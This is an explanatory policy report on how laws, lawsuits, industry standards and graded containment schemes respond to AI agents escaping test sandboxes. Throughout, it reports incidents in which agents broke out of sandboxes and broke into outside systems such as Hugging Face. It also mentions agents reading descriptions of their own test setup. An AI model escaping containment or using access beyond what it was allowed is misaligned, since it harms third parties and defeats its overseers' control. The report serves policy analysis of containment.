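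California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which copying a company's code and data does not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

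New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws with California's around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's law goes further towards regulating training. According to Huxiu, either development or deployment can trigger the law, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

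### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older, more general laws. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

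The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations.

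Bonta's request for court orders may matter more than his request for money. A judge who ordered OpenAI to end the nuisance might have to specify which safeguards would do so. The order could then set containment requirements, which SB 53 lacks, but they would bind only OpenAI.

A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, in a suit that OpenAI calls completely without merit. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece published by Representative Ted Lieu's office, points out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI's staff did not know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a charge of carelessness fits the facts better than one of hacking.

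### A voluntary federal framework and compulsory export controls

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government would ask developers of models above a threshold of hacking ability for up to 30 days' access before they release the models to "trusted partners". The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation criticises this arrangement because outside experts cannot catch errors.

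Developers do not have to take part in the US framework for testing AI models’ hacking powers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline but had not published the text. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The test measures how much damage a model could do, and no published part of the framework covers the sandbox where the developer tests the model. The timing is also late for containment, because a developer has usually run its riskiest tests by the last 30 days before release.

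The government has stronger powers too. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the order rules out any licensing requirement. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Export controls can keep a model away from foreign users, but they do little to stop an agent from attacking a foreign company from a server in California.

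The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is also investigating. On 14 October it demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny.

### Bills before Congress

None of the following proposals is law. The first two come from the article on Lieu's site, and Transformer describes the other three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

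- The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.
- The FRONTIER Act, as revised, would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
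- The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A kill switch works only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July, but it took nine days to connect them with the break-in at Hugging Face. A rule requiring approval before release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

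The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. An on-site evaluator could check the sandbox for open connections before a test began, and the liability rule would give Hugging Face a clearer claim. However, most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can inspect a provider, suspend its service or block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

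Article 2 of the measures excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. This exclusion is similar to the EU's but less ambiguous, so a Chinese developer's in-house test of an agent would fall outside the measures. Other Chinese cybersecurity laws could still apply if the agent broke into somebody's computer. The measures deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights, and do not specify how to isolate a running system.

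China gives containment more attention in its official guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's national cyber security standards committee updated in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but it is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no test that a sandbox must pass.

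The UK has no general AI statute. Regulators for fields such as medicine, finance and data protection apply their existing powers to AI, and AISI tests frontier models only with their developers' consent. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Like American hacking laws, it is hard to apply when nobody knew what an AI agent was doing.

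### International declarations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts would leave out the governments of the two leading AI powers, the US and China, as well as Google and Meta, whose models had escaped from tests, because none of the four signed.

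Researchers have found it easier to agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Some work for government bodies in Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea, and others for a Chinese state research academy, but none works for an American government agency. All contributed as individuals, and the document is, in its own words, "not a policy document", so it does not commit any company or country to anything.

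Its companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including least privilege and the ability to interrupt a running agent. This shows that experts from rival countries can agree on the outline of a containment rule. The main document adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No such agreement exists yet.

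### Different legal traditions

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation. Such EU laws set conditions for putting a product on the market, so the dispute over testing is about when a product reaches the market. American states rely more on disclosure, followed by lawsuits when something goes wrong. China's rules focus on services that reach the public. All three approaches work best for models that companies release on purpose and fit poorly when an agent escapes from a test.

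Liability law has a similar difficulty. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining the company's precautions would do more to encourage better containment.

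### Unequal access to models

A government can't easily write a test for sandboxes without access to capable models that can attack them. The US government can obtain early access to American models, while other governments mostly depend on what developers choose to share. For instance, Anthropic offered the EU's cyber security agency access to its Mythos model, and AISI has had similar arrangements with several developers.

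The export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly access to American models can end. After Anthropic suspended access to its two models, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, 2026). A European standard that relied on an American model for its test attacks could suddenly become unusable. Other countries also cannot adopt the US government's threshold for hacking ability while it remains classified.

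### When a test in one country harms a firm in another

Suppose an American developer hires a company in a second country to test an AI agent, and that company rents servers in a third. The agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's computers in a fourth. The government there can investigate the break-in, but the logs are on the rented servers, and the people who set up the test work for the testing company. The American government may have no rule that covers the test. Each of the four governments could reasonably expect another to take the lead, or all four could demand different reports by different deadlines.

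Under the Commission's argument about Hugging Face, the place where the harm occurred would have authority. That protects victims, but it means a developer can't know in advance which laws will apply to its test, since it doesn't control where an escaped agent goes. A rule based on where the test takes place would be more predictable, but would let developers move risky tests to countries with weak rules. No existing agreement for AI combines the two, but governments could do so by having the host country check the sandbox beforehand and preserving the victim's country's right to investigate afterwards.

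### Rivalry and verification

The US and China both treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Containment slows research, so neither wants to adopt a strict rule that could give the other an advantage. But an escaped agent is as likely to attack a company at home as one abroad, so each government has its own reasons to require good sandboxes, whether or not its rivals do the same. Each has a weaker incentive to limit how capable a model may become, because a country that did so alone would bear most of the burden.

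Any treaty would also need a way for countries to check that the others were complying. Satellites can count missile silos and spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether a sandbox inside it is cut off from the internet. Inspectors could test this from inside, but a government might fear that they would learn what its best models can do or steal the models' weights. None of the technical monitoring methods that Ansari rated would solve this problem.

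Verification is hard even within one country. If California's complaint is right, the public knew of only about a third of OpenAI's incidents until the state investigated. Bonta's office could subpoena a company in its own state, which no government can do to a laboratory in a rival country.

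## Why have developers not agreed on a standard?

Even companies in the same country have no shared rules for containing their agents, and rivalry between governments doesn't explain why. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answer to American authorities, and three of them used the same outside tester. All four have publicly promised to manage the risks of their most capable models, but they have never agreed on what those promises require of a sandbox.

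### The record of voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls". Courts cannot enforce a commitment that is only morally binding, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this one as a continuation of self-regulation.

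The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of the published frameworks also lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and no other developer scored above a D+. In August, Guidelight found that no company it had assessed had published a complete containment plan.

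Such assessments measure containment only indirectly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the index's reviewers relied largely on public information, that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. A company may have good barriers that it keeps secret, or an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. OpenAI, for example, led the index's risk assessment category, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Its agents had escaped to the internet by then, but nothing about this was public yet.

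### Measuring the strength of a barrier

Outsiders grade documents partly because there is no accepted way to grade the barriers themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for evaluations as still needing research.

More data would not solve the whole problem, because a sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Suppose sandbox A lets an agent out once in 1,000 runs, and staff stop it within a minute. Sandbox B lets an agent out once in 10,000 runs, but nobody notices for nine days. In a million runs, A has 1,000 escapes and B has 100, but A's agents spend a total of 1,000 minutes outside, while B's spend about 1.3 million.

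A standard could require both figures without combining them into one score. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation of a frontier model should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the resources available to it and the checks on the results. If testers reported sandbox trials similarly, people could compare two sandboxes without agreeing on an overall score. The lack of a metric is a good reason not to rank developers by containment, but it doesn't justify skipping checks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an agent can open a forbidden website.

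### Cost and competition

Strict containment slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind. Suppose two equal companies each need 100 days to develop a model, and strict containment adds ten days. If both adopt it, they finish together on day 110. If only one does, it finishes ten days after its rival. Both might accept a rule that bound them equally, but neither wants to adopt strict containment before the other does.

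Anthropic cited competition when it changed its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

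The argument has some force, since a pause at Anthropic would not have stopped anyone else. But it only counts against one company pausing by itself, and most containment doesn't require a pause. Checking a sandbox for an open connection, for example, will not make a company lose the race. The argument also assumes that a careful company that stays in the race will make the others more careful. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw little sign of this, and thought the retreat from earlier pledges had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

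Heavier measures, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring, cost enough to matter. The best solution for these is a rule that applies to all competitors at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped on the same terms and everyone could verify it. The institute objects that these offers leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. A containment rule should be easier to agree on, because developers could keep working while following it.

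### Secrecy and liability

Publishing a detailed containment plan could help an attacker by showing which services connect through the barrier. It could also help an agent, which might read the description of its own sandbox, just as OpenAI's agents read the paper about ExploitGym. It also creates legal risk where the law penalises broken promises, as California's does.

A company can avoid much of this risk by showing its plan only to an auditor, and even an audit need not reveal everything. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the test questions or having access to the model's weights. Hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the code it has loaded, let AVERI check which software was running. Google could hide only the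 parts of the code on an agreed list. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, then gave Google a confidential report.

AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, and the trial tested a model's answers rather than a sandbox. But an auditor could apply the same idea to containment by attacking a sandbox in private and publishing only whether the attacks succeeded.

Companies could probably also disclose more than they do. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. Similarly, a sandbox is not very safe if it depends on nobody knowing its layout. Liability is the more serious concern, because a company that publishes more than its rivals takes on more legal risk. A law that required the same disclosures from every developer would remove that disadvantage.

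### The fear of antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to limit what they sell. If several AI companies agreed to delay their strongest models until they had better sandboxes, a court could treat this as a restraint on output. Some restraints of this kind are illegal "per se", which means a court doesn't consider whether they did any good. Even where courts weigh benefits against harms, arguments about public safety have done poorly, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

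The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that because of the uncertainty, the Forum's members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation (training a model on a rival's answers) but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI companies can collaborate on safety standards.

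Their fear has some basis. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted to make sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Antitrust law is only a partial explanation. The Just Security article presumes that existing law permits some sharing of information about security risks, and agreeing on a method for testing sandboxes is much less like price-fixing than agreeing to a joint delay. Three of the largest developers have also been planning a standards body together without waiting for the law to change. The article treats antitrust as a central obstacle, but it relies partly on off-the-record remarks by company employees, and its authors' institute advised on a bill to remove that obstacle.

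That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July. It lists the risks on which companies could work together. One of them is that an AI system might substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to "control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" it. The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation:

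- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk.
- They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

An agreement to run hacking tests only in sealed sandboxes would limit testing, so the second protection would probably cover it. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. A court could still stop them if their plan was likely to increase the risks overall. These are sensible protections against a cartel, but the bill would also keep the companies' notices from the public, so customers might not learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product.

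The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In April 2014, the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their declaration did not protect companies from private lawsuits, and Congress passed a law to settle the matter 20 months later. The agencies have not yet issued a similar declaration for AI. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a science policy tracker, lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction.

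### Fast models and slow standards

ETSI took about a year to turn Britain's 2025 code into a European Standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, roughly one every five weeks. At that rate, it would issue about eleven versions in a year.

Some parts of a containment standard would go out of date much faster than others. The requirement that an agent can't reach a forbidden address could last for years, but testers might need a stronger attacking model every few months. A standards body could fix the requirement and let testers update a separate list of attackers. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, has a similar plan to write modular specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. It could presumably revise one module without reopening the rest.

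A company that can change its policy every five weeks can also weaken it just as quickly, as Anthropic's pause commitment showed. A slower process would at least give other people time to object.

### Closed and downloadable models

Developers can monitor every use of a model they keep in their own data centres, but not of one whose weights they publish. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index and told Axios that this kind of grading penalises openness. It said customers who download a model can build the safety controls their own setting requires. That is true of careful customers, but careless ones can download the same weights.

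One standard could still cover both kinds of model if it gave each duty to whoever is able to carry it out:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the model during training and testing | The developer and its outside testers | The same, until release |
| Isolate an agent in everyday use | The developer or the customer, depending on who hosts the agent | Whoever runs it |
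| Stop an agent that exceeds its limits | The developer or the customer | Whoever runs it |
| Withdraw a faulty version | The developer | Nobody can |

The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to do more before release. The standard would have little effect on someone who ignores it and runs the model at home.

### Moves towards agreement

Since the summer of 2026, developers have moved closer to agreeing that standards are needed, but less so on what they should contain. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Enterprise DNA, an online training company, reports that the letter has 1,268 verified signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter concerns the speed of research rather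 than sandboxes, but checking whether a rival had slowed down would require outside access to its work, as would checking how it contains its agents.

OpenAI has made the most detailed proposals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's plan for voluntary industry standards now, mandatory national rules next and compatible international ones later. Lehane would start with monitoring. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, called for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. The company also wants the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards, including standards for AI that improves itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

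OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now intend to go ahead without federal oversight.

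The standards body that top AI companies have discussed is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies have not said what powers their body would have, and nothing would oblige a competitor to join. Meta may well stay out, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found a variety of proposals but no clear rules.

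### One detailed standard or a common minimum?

Even if developers could agree on one detailed standard, it might be a mistake, because it could entrench poor practice. A standard written in early 2026 might well have allowed live internet access in hacking tests, which AISI described as common practice. A uniform design would also spread any flaw to everyone who used it, as Irregular's faulty test did on a smaller scale.

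A detailed standard would probably also favour large companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.004% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposals, which are largely things it already does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers are also unhappy that the US government keeps its rules for frontier models private. Lehane accepts that regulation could entrench the largest companies, and proposes applying the frontier rules only to a handful of well-funded developers.

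A certificate could also create false confidence. Suppose a certified sandbox is one-fifth as likely as the old one to fail in any given test, and a company therefore runs ten times as many dangerous tests in it. The company should then expect twice as many escapes as before.

A common minimum would require a few results and leave each company to choose its methods. It might consist of four duties:

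- Before a risky test, someone tries to reach forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox, and every attempt fails.
- Someone outside the sandbox can stop every agent within a set time, and has rehearsed doing so.
- The operator records near-misses and shows the record to whoever decides whether work may resume.
- The operator promptly tells any organisation whose systems its agent has broken into.

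OpenAI already supports a legal duty much like the last one. A short list of required results is less likely to lock in poor practice than a detailed design, because a company that invents a better barrier can use it at once. It would also place little burden on most small companies, which never run risky tests. Small companies that do run them should have to follow it, because an agent that escapes from a small company can do as much harm as one that escapes from a large one. Lehane would limit the duty to a handful of developers, which could leave out a specialist tester such as Irregular, where several of the 2026 incidents took place.

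False confidence is harder to avoid, because some companies would do only the minimum. The address check, for example, would have caught Irregular's open connection but not the flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July. Companies should therefore publish which checks they passed and when, rather than call a sandbox safe.

Most obstacles to a detailed standard hardly apply to such a list. The checks would cost companies little, reveal little about a sandbox's design and rarely need to change. Liability is still an obstacle, because a company that accepted the list would give courts a definite standard to hold it to, and would want its rivals to accept the same risk. Three companies can't commit Meta, xAI or Mistral to the list, so the minimum would probably have to be set by law.

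## Could AI use graded containment levels, as biology does?

A common minimum does not specify how much more protection a dangerous test needs than an ordinary one. Biologists and nuclear engineers dealt with the same problem by sorting their work into levels, each with its own safeguards.

### Biosafety levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, each of which adds safety measures to those of the level below. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe them in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*.

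| Level | Example | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and basic hygiene, with work on open benches |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open work inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, treated waste |

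The level depends on the work as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised level 2 for routine tests on patients' samples but level 3 for growing the virus, because a culture contains far more of it. If an unfamiliar virus closely resembles one that requires level 4, the manual keeps it at level 4 until researchers have enough data to justify a change.

The scientist in charge makes the first assessment. Institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering have long also needed a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. Laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous pathogens must register with a federal programme, whose inspectors can arrive without notice, and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. But the manual is only advice, and a privately funded laboratory that holds none of the pathogens that require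 registration may never see a federal biosafety inspector.

### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. An accident in category 1 could seriously harm people beyond the site. In category 2 the serious effects would stay on the site, and in category 3 they would stay close to the accident.

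For most nuclear facilities, the operator adds up the radioactive material in the building and compares the total with published quantities. Under the US Department of Energy's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in category 3, and 900 grams put it in category 2. Safety equipment doesn't lower the category, because the category reflects what an accident could do if that equipment failed. The operator then writes a safety analysis, which the department must approve. The department can also inspect the site and penalise violations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts similarly, by identifying the capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without additional safeguards.

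In both fields, people can identify the hazard and test the barrier. A laboratory can identify a bacterium, and an operator can weigh plutonium. The standard filter for a high-level laboratory must catch 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, and the manual calls for yearly tests of level 3 facilities. Accident records also show what the barriers miss. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of laboratory infection, and fewer than a fifth were linked to a known accident. Many of the rest probably came from breathing in droplets that nobody noticed, which helps explain why so many biosafety measures control the air.

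Even a laboratory at the highest containment level can leak. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil from the site's old drains, and that construction vehicles had carried it out. People at the site knew the drains needed work, but a disagreement over who should pay had delayed it. The government department that licensed the site also funded research there, and a later review recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive.

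The drains and Artifactory, the package service in the OpenAI case, were both shared services that crossed the barrier. Some people had seen signs of trouble with each beforehand. A graded scheme therefore has to cover supporting services and specify who must repair them.

### Anthropic's safety levels and RAND's security levels

Anthropic borrowed the idea from biology in September 2023, when its first scaling policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

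In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. The safeguards protected the model's weights against theft and made it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They did not specify how to build a sandbox for a hacking test. In December 2025, METR listed security for the weights and limits on deployment among the common elements of twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's safety levels became much less binding in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause, and the company now relies mainly on risk reports.

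Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a different scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should keep away from the weights:

- Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- Level 2 should stop a professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- Level 3 should stop a criminal group of about ten people with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider.
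- Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading state, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- Level 5 should stop such a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. The cost of the strongest measures is still uncertain, so *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a small pilot to estimate it.

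RAND's levels would not have protected Hugging Face, because they address theft of model weights. But rating a barrier by the attacker it can stop is a good idea for sandboxes too. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, has already rated models' safeguards this way. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use.

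### A proposed national hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would make graded hazard levels official. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to check whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

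The proposal explicitly copies the biosafety levels and the nuclear categories, but it doesn't contain a scale, so the agencies would still have to choose every threshold. Testing a draft against real incidents would help, because a scale that put OpenAI's July test at a low level would obviously be wrong. The examiners would be inside the leading developers, so they could miss tests run by contractors such as Irregular. Their work would also be limited to national security, and it isn't clear that this would include an agent that breaks into a small foreign company.

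Congress has considered other versions. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department develop "containment protocols" based on its own test results, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) called for licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the act's tiers are based on developers' size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a yearly independent audit.

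An organization's size is a poor guide to how strong its sandbox should be, since a small contractor may run dangerous hacking tests. Biosafety levels avoid this problem because they apply to the work, whoever does it.

### Checking whether a company complies

A containment level means little if a company awards it to itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits. These rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish at AAL-4, with near certainty, that a sandbox is weak.

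| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model from outside | Obvious gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or more, with sample logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Careless practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
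| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to every system and decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors would probably have missed the open connection at Irregular, because they take a company's statements largely at face value and Anthropic believed that the tests were offline. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, so they might have found the connection if the sample had included an affected test. They also see escalation logs, where they could have found OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

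Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 seems the lowest level useful for containment, because the failures of 2026 were in settings and decisions that an outsider can't see by questioning a model. Brundage works at AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Gemini, and auditors would gain from compulsory audits, which is a reason to look closely at who pays them. AAL-3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

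### An illustrative three-level scheme

The scheme below is an illustration that no organisation has adopted. Like the biosafety levels it is modelled on, it takes the planned work into account, grading it together with the model.

| | Basic | Guarded | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model only produces text | An agent can run code, use a network or hold credentials | An agent's task is to attack a system, its safeguards are reduced, or nobody has measured its hacking ability |
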